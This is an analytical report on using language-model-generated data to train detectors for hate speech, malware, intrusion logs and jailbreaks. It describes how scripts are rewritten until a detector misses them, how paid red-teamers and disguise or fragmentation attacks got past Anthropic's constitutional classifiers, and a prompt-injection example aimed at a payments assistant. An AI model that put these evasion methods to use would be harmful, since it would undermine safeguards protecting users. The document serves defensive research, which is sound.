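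PersonaHate's seeds are 4chan posts from 2016 to 2019, so they cannot contain coded terms invented later. The researchers also kept only posts that Google's Perspective API, an existing toxicity detector, had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. A post that used a coded term Perspective did not recognise would probably have been excluded. The language models could still have added some coded prejudice, which was one of the project's aims, but an average F1 score doesn't measure how much of it the detectors catch.

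Real examples and good generators are both scarcer for languages with fewer speakers online. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) used several language models to label real web text, then tested hate-speech detectors on 16 benchmarks in four languages. F1 rose by 10.6 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.6 percent for one with 14 billion, which is encouraging for small detectors. However, the labelled sets were severely unbalanced, especially in languages with few resources.

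A team could have a model write the missing hateful examples, but the best way to do this is not obvious. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) points to a lack of studies comparing the methods. It cites one finding that generated text can be better than machine translation for training models on questions of cultural common sense. Translation would be a particularly poor way to produce hate speech, since an insult may be mild or meaningless in another language, and local stereotypes would be missing.

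Synthetic data has worked for recognising whether Italian text is inclusive, a task that depends heavily on social norms. In *Artificial Conversations, Real Results* (2025), models fine-tuned on synthetic text did better than the alternatives on both real and synthetic tests. Italian marks gender in many words, which gives a generator specific features to vary, but few forms of toxicity are so closely tied to grammar.

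Dialect is likely to cause more false alarms than missed attacks. If a generator writes all its harmless examples in standard English, a detector may learn to treat spellings and expressions from other dialects as signs of toxicity. Asking the generator for harmless text in a dialect might help, but it could produce a caricature. Real, harmless conversations among speakers of the dialect are a safer source, if the team has permission to use them.

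### Whose judgement the labels carry

The text of a real email about new bank details may not show whether it is phishing, but the imagined team can find out by phoning the supplier. A generated email has no real sender, so the team sets the label in advance by specifying that the sender is an impostor. The label is correct if the generator follows that instruction.

Whether a joke about a religion is toxic depends on the definition of toxicity, and *Guardians and Offenders* collects definitions from technology companies that differ. Google's Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a remark is likely to drive people out of a conversation, whereas Meta and X focus on hostility towards people with certain characteristics. A rude remark about someone's cooking could meet Jigsaw's definition but not Meta's or X's.

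Whether a statement is toxic also depends on who says it. Members of a group may use a word among themselves that would be a slur from anyone else, and a generated sentence has no speaker unless the team invents one. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked their annotators whether each statement would be harmful if a person had written it, and separately if an AI system had, because they suspected that readers apply different standards. They also asked about positive stereotypes, such as that a group is naturally talented at something. The writer may intend these as praise, but the people described may still find them demeaning.

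If a team asks a model only for "toxic comments", the developer's safety training affects both what the model treats as toxic and which toxic statements it will write. If a judge model then checks the labels, its standard for toxicity also affects which examples are kept. The detector learns the resulting standard as if it were a general definition of toxic language.

Human checks only partly correct this. Annotators agreed that 94.5 percent of the toxic statements in a difficult part of ToxiGen were hate speech, but they could judge only what GPT-3 had written. If nobody thought to ask for a remark that another community considers offensive, no annotator will notice that it is missing. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose ToxiGen's minority groups from an American perspective. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used eight generators and several judges, which reduces dependence on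 any one model, but models that share a norm will agree even when that norm is wrong for a particular community.

Some apparent detection errors may reflect disagreement about how severe a post must be to count as toxic. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 of 85 percent on one of the four benchmarks in the PersonaHate study and 55 percent on another. The second benchmark rates severity on a continuous scale, so researchers have to choose the point at which a post counts as hateful. A detector could score badly just because its developers chose a different threshold.

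Phishing detection and toxicity moderation both have clear cases and disputed ones. Almost everyone would call a direct racist threat toxic, while an aggressive marketing email can be hard to classify as phishing even when all the facts are known. But disputed cases make up a much larger share of moderation than of phishing detection, and adding more synthetic examples cannot resolve them.

A platform that wants a toxicity detector should write its own rules before it generates training data, and ask members of the affected groups to label a sample that includes the friendly insults and reclaimed words outsiders are likely to misread. The platform can then measure false alarms for each group. If two communities have very different norms, it could train a detector for each, since small classifiers take little compute to train, but it would need a separate set of human labels for each community.

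## Malware and network intrusion

Malware and logs written by a language model can look convincing and still be invalid. A malware variant with one misplaced bracket may not run, and a variant that runs may no longer do any harm. Each log entry has to agree with the other entries that the same computer would have written. Phishing emails leave more room for error, because somebody may fall for even a badly written one.

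Suppose the fraudsters in the running example attach a script to their email. A detector could read the script's code. It could instead read a feature table, with one row for each script and one column for each measurement, such as the number of files the script opens. Or it could read event records, the log entries created when an employee opens the attachment and one program starts another. A language model can write all three kinds of data, but it writes some better than others.

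### Checking that generated code still works

The easiest check is to test whether the code is well formed, which takes moments with a compiler or syntax checker. The team can then run the code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, to see whether it crashes. The check that takes the most work is comparing which files the variant and the original change, which programs they start and which addresses they contact. This check matters because a variant can compile and run smoothly even if it has lost the code that steals passwords.

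Even that comparison is incomplete, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Some malware acts only on a certain date, or does nothing if it detects a sandbox, so the comparison covers only the behaviour that the test triggers.

In training data, a variant that crashes is a smaller problem than one that has become harmless. If the detector reads files without running them, a broken copy of a password stealer still contains the instructions the detector should learn to recognise. A working script that has lost those instructions is harmless but still labelled "malware", so it teaches the detector to raise false alarms.

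### Retraining a detector on rewritten scripts

In December 2024, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an early test of this approach, *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. The researchers used language models to rewrite real malicious scripts in JavaScript, the language of most scripts in web pages, because they had found that the models struggled to write working malware from scratch. The results for GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that this is no longer true of the strongest models, but rewriting still has the advantage of starting from a script that works.

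A language model rewrote each script several times. After every rewrite, a tool simulated many of the paths the script could take and listed its actions, such as redirecting the visitor or changing the page. The researchers discarded any rewrite whose actions or network activity differed from the original's. From the rest, they kept the version their own detector rated least suspicious, and the model rewrote that one next. By the end, the detector classified 88 percent of a few hundred malicious scripts as harmless.

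Checking after each rewrite matters because errors accumulate. If a rewrite preserves the script's behaviour 95 percent of the time, the chance that five unchecked rewrites all preserve it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. A single check at the end would catch the failures, but the team would have wasted any rewrites made after the script broke.

To test whether the rewritten scripts improved detection, Unit 42 made 10,000 rewritten versions of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added them to the training set. Retraining the detector raised its detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later by 10 percent. The company then trained a version of the detector on tens of thousands of rewritten samples and put it into its web-filtering product.

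This is a good test in one important respect, because the scripts are real and newer than any of the seeds. A detector that had only learned to recognise machine writing would have gained little on scripts that were probably written mostly by people. However, Unit 42 does not give the original detection rate. If it was 80 percent, a 10 percent rise could mean 88 or 90 percent. The company also gives no false-positive rate, and it describes adding rewritten malicious scripts to the training set but no rewritten harmless ones. The new detector might therefore wrongly flag more websites whose developers used a language model. The figures also come from a vendor reporting on its own product.

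The researchers suggest that the retrained detector is less affected by superficial changes, and their examples of new detections support this. One script that the detector caught in late 2024 closely resembled a password stealer from May 2022, but sent the stolen passwords out through the messaging service Telegram. Rewriting helped the detector recognise a modified version of a known attack. Rewriting could not have supplied an attack with entirely different behaviour, because the check would have discarded it.

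A language model may also leave a less obvious mark on the training data than older tools do. Conventional programs for disguising JavaScript make predictable changes, so a detector trained on their output could learn to spot the tool. Unit 42 found that scripts rewritten by a language model were much closer to the originals in textual randomness than scripts from a popular disguising tool were.

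### Whole programs need more repair

*LLMalMorph* (2025) deals with complete Windows programs in C and C++, which can spread one task across several files and must be compiled, unlike short web scripts that a browser runs as they are. An open-source language model rewrote ten malware samples one function at a time and produced 618 variants. When a variant failed to compile, a researcher corrected the syntax, repaired the project settings or restored code that the model had replaced with a placeholder.

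An expert repaired the variants that would not compile, but compiling did not guarantee that a variant still worked. For four of the samples, the researchers examined variants that evaded detection and found that at least 66 percent had kept their original behaviour, so up to a third may have changed.

The 618 variants are also less varied than their number suggests. The researchers added the rewritten functions cumulatively, so each variant in a series differed from the one before it by a single function. The method also requires source code, but defenders mostly collect compiled programs, so they usually couldn't use it on an unfamiliar program found on a company laptop.

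Functional checks can also distort coverage, as refusals do, if complex programs fail them more often than simple ones. The team should therefore record failures by program type and focus repairs on the types that fail most.

### Skipping the file altogether

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) needs no functional checks because it never produces a file. It doesn't use a language model, but it is a useful comparison because it addresses the same shortage. It works with MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and condenses them into an embedding of 128 numbers. MalConv's final layer uses only those numbers to classify the program as malicious or benign, so *Phantomware* generates the numbers directly.

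The method starts from real harmless programs. It picks some whose embeddings lie close to the new malware and others at the outer edges of the harmless group. It then shifts each embedding, g, towards the malware:

m = g + αΔ

Δ is the average difference between the new malware and the chosen harmless programs, with more weight on the numbers that separate the two groups cleanly. One malware sample is enough to calculate it. The multiplier α is a random value between 0.1 and 1, so some new points stay close to harmless software and others move well away from it. Rullo labels every new point m as malware and retrains the final layer on a mixture of these points and real programs.

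To imitate a new campaign, Rullo took 57 malware families, which are groups of related programs, and treated each in turn as new. Rullo trained MalConv on only five samples from that family and tens of thousands from the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. Across all the families, MalConv detected 510 of the 570 test samples, including all ten for 34 families. Rullo then retrained it with 50 synthetic embeddings for each of the 23 families where it had missed samples. The total rose to 558, and detection improved for 20 of the 23.

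Retraining also raised the false-positive rate, from below 1 percent to between 1 and 8 percent, depending on the malware family. At 8 percent, a company that scanned a million harmless files would get 80,000 false alarms. Rullo rightly presents this as a normal trade-off, but a team can also catch more malware by lowering the detector's threshold. The paper does not compare retraining with lowering the threshold at the same false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how much the synthetic embeddings contributed.

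In another of Rullo's tests, the shift pointed towards a randomly chosen, unrelated family. Detection was worse for 14 of the 23 families but equal or better for the other 9. For those 9, the gain seems to have come more from moving the boundary closer to harmless software than from anything specific to the new campaign.

Rullo also tested 11 established methods that alter real malware files. Not counting functional checks, these took about 655 minutes per family in total, whereas Phantomware took about six. Rullo considers the checks unnecessary when the files serve only as training data. The 11 methods produced 2 to 155 usable files per family. Variety in the examples helped more than quantity. For a family called Vflooder, five files from one method were enough for the retrained detector to catch all ten test samples, while 49 files from another raised the number caught only from one to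 four. With Phantomware, 500 synthetic embeddings worked no better than 50.

Combining the files from all the methods gave detection rates similar to Phantomware's except for five malware families, where Phantomware did better. Phantomware's main advantage is therefore speed. However, its embeddings work with only one version of MalConv, so a team that replaces the detector cannot reuse them. Analysts also cannot inspect an embedding to see what kind of attack it represents.

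### Feature tables from a fine-tuned GPT model

The columns of a feature table constrain one another, so these tables are harder to generate than they seem, even though they do not have to run as code does. If a row says that an app requests 12 permissions, such as access to contacts or text messages, exactly 12 of the individual permission columns should be marked. A row can also be consistent but describe an app that nobody would build.

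*LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (Rollinson and Polatidis, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to write such rows. The real data came from KronoDroid, a public collection that records the permissions of Android apps and how often each app makes various requests to the operating system. The researchers chose three groups of malware: BankBot, which steals banking passwords; Locker/SLocker, which locks phones for ransom; and Airpush/StopSMS, which combines intrusive advertising with programs that secretly send text messages.

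Getting the model to write usable rows took considerable work. When it wrote plain tables, the number of columns ranged from 179 to more than 7,000. A more explicit format helped, but the model then invented columns. After the researchers fixed that, it repeated identical rows until they put an example in the prompt. OpenAI's automated moderation also rejected the fine-tuning data at first because it contained words such as "malware", although the data consisted only of measurements of apps.

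After cleaning the data, the researchers had 392 synthetic rows for BankBot and 301 for Locker/SLocker. They trained five standard classifiers on each malware group in three ways, always with real harmless apps as the other class. The table shows the lowest and highest recall among the five classifiers.

| Malware | Real training data | Real and synthetic | Synthetic malware only |
|---|---|---|---|
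| BankBot | 99–100% | 98–100% | 18–48% |
| Locker/SLocker | 97–99% | 95–99% | 1–18% |
| Airpush/StopSMS | 96–98% | 96–97% | 61–79% |

Classifiers trained on synthetic malware alone were useless for detecting ransomware and poor at detecting banking malware. Their false-positive rates were at most 5 percent, but they missed most of the real malware. Learning to recognize machine-written rows instead of malware would produce this pattern, since all the malware in training came from GPT-4.1-mini and all the harmless rows came from real apps. For ransomware, two of the classifiers had AUROC scores of 0.35 and 0.38, so they usually ranked real ransomware as less suspicious than ordinary apps.

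The results for mixed data are weak evidence on whether synthetic rows help, because real data alone already gave nearly perfect results and left almost no room for improvement. The mixed test set also included synthetic rows, so its scores don't measure performance on real malware alone. Adding a few hundred synthetic rows to well over a thousand real ones did little damage, but Rollinson and Polatidis acknowledge that it remains to be tested whether synthetic rows would help a team with only 50 real samples.

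They attribute the better results for Airpush/StopSMS partly to more thorough fine-tuning. For that group, the model trained on 150 real rows in three passes, compared with 50 rows in one pass for the others. This is plausible, but the malware also differed, and some kinds may be easier to imitate. Fine-tuning on all 1,297 real BankBot samples would have cost an estimated $74 and shown fairly directly whether more data closes the gap.

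Research on network traffic has also produced conflicting results about training on synthetic data. Rollinson and Polatidis cite a study by Chalé and Bastian, where training on synthetic data did worse unless at least 15 percent of the real data remained, and one by Rahman and colleagues, which reached high accuracy with synthetic data alone. Neither study used a language model to generate its synthetic data.

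### Comparing language models with other generators

Feature tables are the most common format in this field, used in 28 of the 35 security papers that Kanchi and colleagues reviewed. Of the 32 papers with data problems, 20 had too little training data or a biased set, 14 had drift, and 6 reported attackers who altered their samples to fool the classifier.

Kanchi and colleagues then tested generators on seven security tasks, using real data and the classifiers that the original researchers had recommended. Two of the generators, GReaT and REaLTabFormer, were language models. Both write each row as text and are based on GPT-2 or a reduced version of it, so they are far smaller and older than the frontier models used in the rest of this field.

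The team also built its own generator, Nimai, which is not a large language model. Nimai compresses a real row into a short code, blanks out part or all of the code, uses a small network to fill in the blanks, and expands the result into a new row. The new row stays close to the real one when Nimai blanks out only a little, but it can differ much more from any real example when Nimai blanks out everything, because only the label then guides the result.

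The table gives the best reliable gain in F-score (another name for F1) for each task. The gains are relative, so a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20 percent.

| Task | Best reliable gain | Generator | Result for the two language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that hijack internet addresses | 33% | Nimai | Losses of 72% and 15% |
| Secret cryptocurrency mining on home devices | 17% | Nimai | Both failed |
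| Malware types, Microsoft collection | 14% | TabDDPM | Both failed |
| Malware types over 12 months | 59% in one month | Nimai | Both failed |
| Malware traffic on the Tor network | 16% | REaLTabFormer | One failed |
| Privacy categories of web cookies | 2% | SMOTE | Both failed |
| Operating systems, from network traffic | None | None | Both failed |

GReaT failed on six of the seven tasks, mostly because the rows were too long. A row of 1,804 measurements became about 17,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and GReaT's underlying model could handle only 1,024. For the mining task, with 273 measurements per row, one pass through the training data would have taken about 5,700 hours. On the one task it completed, detecting address hijackers, the rows it generated reduced the classifier's F-score by 72 percent.

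Modern models can read far more than 1,024 tokens, so the length limit is weak evidence of what frontier models can do. The Android experiment is better evidence, because GPT-4.1-mini could write rows with hundreds of columns and the results for ransomware were still very poor. A language model has read a great deal of ordinary code and English, but it has probably seen far fewer tables of how often ransomware makes each request to an operating system, and 50 examples give it little data for learning how those numbers vary together.

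REaLTabFormer was the only generator to produce a reliable gain on the Tor traffic task, where harmless and malicious traffic overlapped heavily. This is evidence that language models are still worth trying for tabular data. The researchers think REaLTabFormer succeeded because it stops training when its output begins to resemble the real data too closely or not closely enough. The task was also a much easier setting than most of the others, with 8,115 real training examples and only 175 columns.

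The best results came from the task with the least data, which was identifying hijackers, networks that repeatedly claim internet addresses belonging to others. Only 180 networks were available for training, 17 of them known hijackers. The classifier's F-score for hijackers was 60.5 percent, so Nimai's 32.6 percent gain would bring it to about 80 percent. But simpler methods came close on some tasks. SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates new points on a line between similar examples, raised the F-score for cryptocurrency mining by 14 percent, compared with Nimai's 17 percent.

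Synthetic data did not help when the real labels were unreliable. In the cookie data, 3,707 examples had the same measurements as examples with a different label, and no generator can resolve that contradiction. To test the effect of bad labels, Kanchi and colleagues mislabeled a fifth of the harmless networks in the hijacking task. The same generators that had improved the classifier then made it up to 37 percent worse. A team with a few hundred doubtful examples would do better to check their labels than to generate more data from them.

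### Recovering from drift with 64 labels

One of the seven tasks was to sort Windows malware into types over a year. The classifier trained on the first month's samples, and its F-score had fallen below 37 percent by the fifth and sixth months after that. Kanchi and colleagues tested whether a few newer samples could restore the score. They chose between 9 and 64 samples that the classifier was least certain about, from an earlier month in which drift had appeared, and labeled them correctly. Nimai then generated five variations of each, plus more general examples from the first month's data.

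| Training data | F-score, month 5 | F-score, month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 36.4 | 33.6 |
| First month and newly labelled samples | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| First month and synthetic data, no new labels | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| First month, new labels and synthetic data | 59.8 | 53.9 |

The new labels alone did not help, since a few dozen samples hardly affect a classifier trained on hundreds. Combined with synthetic variations, they raised the sixth-month score by 60 percent over the original. In the fifth month, though, synthetic data without any new labels did about as well, so the main benefit there came from training on a wider range of examples from the start.

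These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried new labels from each of the earlier months and reported the month that worked best, but a security team could not know in advance which month that would be. The method made no difference in the other ten months, when the classifier had declined less. It looks most useful as a quick repair after a sudden drop in performance.

### Microsoft's three ways to generate logs

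Event records contain more language than feature tables do. A typical entry includes the name of a program, the program that started it and the command an attacker typed. In May 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of three ways to generate such records. Each method produces a set of log entries from a description of what the attacker did and a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

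The simplest way to generate logs uses a series of expert-written prompts. A model receives the scenario and writes the log over several turns, so that later entries can follow from earlier ones, and a separate model evaluates the log. This method gave inconsistent results and handled multi-stage attacks poorly.

The second way uses three agents, which are models with separate roles. One writes the log, another criticises it and a third suggests specific improvements, and they repeat the cycle several times. The third way is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. A judge model compares each generated log with a real one, gives partial credit if the meaning is right and deducts some credit if the text is not identical.

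Microsoft tested the prompts and the agents on three collections of attack logs:

- ten attack simulations by its own researchers, each with a narrow goal such as stealing passwords from a Windows server;
- the Security Datasets Project, a public collection of malicious and harmless records from several platforms;
- ATLASv2, which records ten multi-stage attacks on two Windows machines, along with realistic background activity.

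The measure was recall, which here means the share of expected log entries that the model reproduced, not the share of attacks that a detector caught. The agents had much higher recall than the prompts on all three collections, and the best results came from combining agents with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

Recall of this kind does not penalize made-up entries. If a real attack leaves ten log entries and the model writes 40, nine of which match, its recall is 90 percent even though the other 31 match nothing. The matching was also lenient. The judge compared the program, its parent and the meaning of the command, and accepted a program's name alone where the real log gave its full path.

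That leniency hides the main weakness Microsoft found in the agents' logs. The logs usually had the right events in the right order, but their file locations, command details and service names differed noticeably from those in real logs. Microsoft says this limits the logs' use for testing detectors. The same weakness would be at least as harmful in training, because a detector could learn to look for wrong file locations and then miss real attacks, in which the file locations are always right.

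Reinforcement learning was meant to correct these details, and Microsoft calls the early experiments promising. But the method needs many real attack logs for comparison. The researchers expanded their hundreds of examples into thousands by rewording the descriptions and changing details, and still concluded that they would need substantially more. This makes the method poorly suited to a company that wants synthetic logs because it has few real ones.

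Microsoft concludes that generated logs can reduce the need for expensive laboratory tests "without sacrificing realism or safety", but the claim about realism is hard to reconcile with the differences Microsoft describes. The evidence better supports its more cautious statement that generated logs can complement laboratory work in the early design of a detection rule. Microsoft published measurements of the logs themselves, but testing a detector trained on them would be much more informative.

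### Checking generated logs for consistency

A generated log can be wrong even if every entry in it is plausible. In this invented example, an employee opens the fraudsters' attachment. The number after each program identifies a particular run.

| Time | Program | Started by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Email program (4120) | Desktop (988) | Opens the attachment |
| 09:14:05 | Script runner (5316) | Email program (4120) | Starts |
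| 09:14:03 | Script runner (5316) | Email program (4120) | Connects to an outside address |
| 09:14:09 | Archive tool (5544) | Script runner (5361) | Packs a folder of invoices |

The script runner connects to the outside address two seconds before it starts. The archive tool's parent is run 5361, which does not exist, presumably because the model swapped two digits. A reader, or a judge model that looks at one entry at a time, could easily miss both errors.

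Ordinary software can find such errors reliably. A short program can check that every parent process exists and started before its child, that no process acts before it starts or after it stops, and that the user had logged in. Other checks compare the log with the company's systems to confirm that the computer exists, that its version of Windows keeps the program in that folder, and that the user has permission to open the invoices. If the company also records network traffic, the connection must appear there too, with the same address and nearly the same time.

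A log that passes these checks is possible but can still be unrealistic. A real computer writes thousands of routine entries around an attack, and a synthetic attack in an otherwise empty log would be very easy to detect. The team could insert the synthetic entries into real logs from a quiet day, adjusting the times and run numbers to fit. It should also insert harmless activity in the same way, or the detector may learn to recognise signs of insertion instead of signs of an attack.

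Single commands avoid most of these difficulties. Momeni and colleagues used Simula to generate commands for remote control, each one line of text that a detector can judge without knowing what happened before it. A syntax checker can confirm that a command is well formed without running it. A command also contains no run number that the generating model could get wrong, and any network address in it can be a placeholder. But a single command lacks the context needed to distinguish an administrator's legitimate use from an attacker's.

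### Which formats suit a language model

Language models are better suited to generating scripts and commands than compiled programs. Public examples of scripts and commands are plentiful, the detector reads much the same text that the model writes, and automated checks can reject most failures. The evidence is also strongest for this kind of data, since Unit 42 measured an improvement on newer real attacks. Compiled programs are harder because the team needs source code and someone to repair it.

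Language models are a poor first choice for writing feature tables. Methods designed for numbers, such as Nimai or even SMOTE, take less effort and have produced better results. A team that still wants to use a language model can ask it to write a script instead of a table row, then measure the script's features with its usual software. The values in the row will then be consistent with one another because they all come from an actual script. This doesn't work for features that depend on behaviour over months, such as how often a network claims addresses that belong to others.

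For event records, a language model is good at proposing an attacker's next step and what a command might look like, while ordinary software is better at generating times, run numbers and file locations. A team could have the model write 200 attack scenarios, carry out only a few dozen of them in a laboratory to obtain real logs, and use those logs as templates for the rest.

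## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into an email or other material that the model reads for someone else. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

Suppose the imagined team's company gives its accounts department an AI assistant that reads suppliers' emails and updates payment records. An employee who gets the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it, while a fraudster whose email tells it to change a supplier's bank details has injected a prompt. A detector can recognise the employee's request by its subject. But the fraudster asks for something the assistant does every day, so the detector has to detect that the instruction comes from someone with no right to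 give it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is the fullest published account of training detectors on model-written attacks. It describes how Anthropic generated the data, trained detectors to catch jailbreaks and paid outsiders to try to beat them. The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use.

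### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic's detectors work in pairs, with an input classifier that reads what the user sends and an output classifier that reads the answer while the model is writing it. The training data for both start from a "constitution", Anthropic's term for a set of paired rules describing harmful and harmless content.

For chemical weapons, the harmful rules cover subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless rules cover ordinary chemistry (common medicines, school experiments), ordinary subjects outside chemistry (gardening, film reviews) and harmful subjects outside chemistry (phishing scams). The classifier learns to let phishing scams through because it is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and other safeguards have to deal with fraud.

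A helpful-only model writes questions on all the subjects in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes refusals, since even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. The researchers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, varying the operator's instructions and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so the labels should still be correct.

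Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, and automating it adds further disguises. The researchers give a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages. Some of these attacks don't work, and Sharma and colleagues warn that training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer out of a helpful-only model, much as Unit 42 checked that each rewritten script still did what the original did.

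Finally, Anthropic added a pool of harmless questions and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations. The researchers also trained the input classifier to block any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the subject, because the output classifier might not be able to read a coded answer.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Anthropic's output classifier scores an answer after every token, because chatbots display answers as they write them and a check at the end would often come too late. Each score estimates whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and generation stops as soon as a score passes the threshold.

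Each training answer has T tokens but only one label, y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

L = λL_next + Σ L_error(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

where p_t is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after t tokens, and L_error is the penalty for being far from the true label. L_next measures how badly the classifier predicts the next token of the text. Including it helps the classifier keep its general knowledge of language while it learns the new task, and λ sets how much it counts.

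Suppose a classifier scores the four tokens of a harmless answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, the answer would stop at the third token, regardless of the fourth score. If training penalises each score separately, the total penalty is about 3.0, and the fourth token adds little to it. If training penalises the highest score so far at each token, the 0.9 counts twice and the total is about 4.9. The second method matches how the classifier is used, but the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Anthropic starts with separate scores and shifts gradually to the highest score so far, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

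The classifiers seem to stop answers early enough. In a test of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, only 117 had revealed harmful information by the time the output classifier cut them off.

The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was a half-percentage-point increase in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

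### The system that people attacked

Sharma and colleagues report results for two main systems, and the strongest claims about one do not apply to the other.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers fine-tuned from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Automated red-teaming data | Included | Left out |
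| Tested by | People, for more than 3,000 estimated hours | 5,681 automated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | Not reported | 23.7% |

For the first system, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to get ten questions answered. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the method got answered. A model graded each answer against the points an unrestricted model usually makes, and half the usual score counted as a success.

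None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

The 3,000-hour figure is the conservative end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' reports of their own hours. Participants may well have overstated those hours.

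Several thousand hours of attacks by people with money at stake are better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, because people adapt when an attack fails. However, the system refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for anyone to have sold it as a chatbot. A filter that refused everything would survive any amount of red teaming, so the test cannot show how much of the system's strength came from recognising attacks and how much from refusing anything vaguely similar.

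The grading also overstated the attacks' success in some ways and understated it in others. The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that collected points through length alone, so some of the recorded successes would probably have been of little use to a real attacker. However, participants were paid for answers with only half the usual detail, so they had little reason to try for more. One report appeared to get answers to all ten questions, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

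Anthropic later tried a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the defence. The prompts succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. An improved pair of classifiers covering the same topics let even fewer succeed while refusing only about 1.7 percent of ordinary traffic. This suggests that the 44 percent refusal rate was largely unnecessary, although nobody had designed the prompts to beat the improved version.

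### The system that customers could use

The second system has a much longer list of harmless rules. The researchers left out the automated red-teaming data because its "harmless" examples were too close to the forbidden subjects and blurred the boundary. This suggests that hard negatives can resemble harmful examples too closely to be useful, at least when a model both writes and labels them.

The 5,681 test attempts used techniques and transformations that did not appear in the training data. The classifiers beat three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job, and used less compute than any of them. This is good evidence that, for a well-defined subject, training a narrow detector works better than prompting a larger general model.

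The 95 percent figure still calls for some caution, because all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions and no person adapted them after seeing what the classifiers blocked. The researchers also set the thresholds using a collection of jailbreak attempts that included the held-out ones, so the figure may slightly overstate the classifiers' performance.

Refusals increased by 0.38 points across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them, but most of those users weren't asking about chemistry. In conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4 percent. They wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26 percent in a much harder one, so a professional chemist would find the system far more obstructive than the overall increase suggests.

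### Why harmless rules help catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless rules. The classifiers still trained on plenty of harmless text from the contractors' pool. Including the examples from the rules improved robustness by more than 40 percent.

Harmless training examples can help a detector catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier gives innocent questions about cleaning products a score of 0.7. The threshold must then be above 0.7 to keep false alarms within the limit, so attacks that score 0.6 get through. If the classifier learns to give those questions 0.1, the researchers can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the attacks, which still score 0.6.

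The researchers then removed one group of harmless rules at a time. Each removal made the results worse, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most to both classifiers. The examples of harmful subjects outside chemistry also helped, presumably because they taught the classifiers to count only harmful chemistry as "harmful". If the imagined team wants a detector for payment fraud alone, its harmless class should probably include ordinary spam.

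Training the classifier from a base model also gave better results than training it from a model that already had Anthropic's usual safety training. The researchers suspect that the safety-trained model had learned a broader definition of harm, which conflicted with the rules.

Larger classifiers, more training data and a wider range of transformations each generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger classifiers also made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry. The results for data and transformations are encouraging for teams that generate attacks to train on, because they can add both without collecting new real examples. Teams that want a small detector, however, may have to accept that it catches fewer attacks.

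### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) described two types of attack that could get past the paired design. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a longer text. In the other, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that it makes no sense without the question.

More synthetic data would not have solved the second problem, because the output classifier was not given the question and so lacked the information it needed to recognize a disguised answer. These attacks also make the model less capable, since it has to assemble or disguise text. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one such attack and to 49 percent under another. Because the drop varied so much between the two, attackers may well find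 versions that reduce accuracy less.

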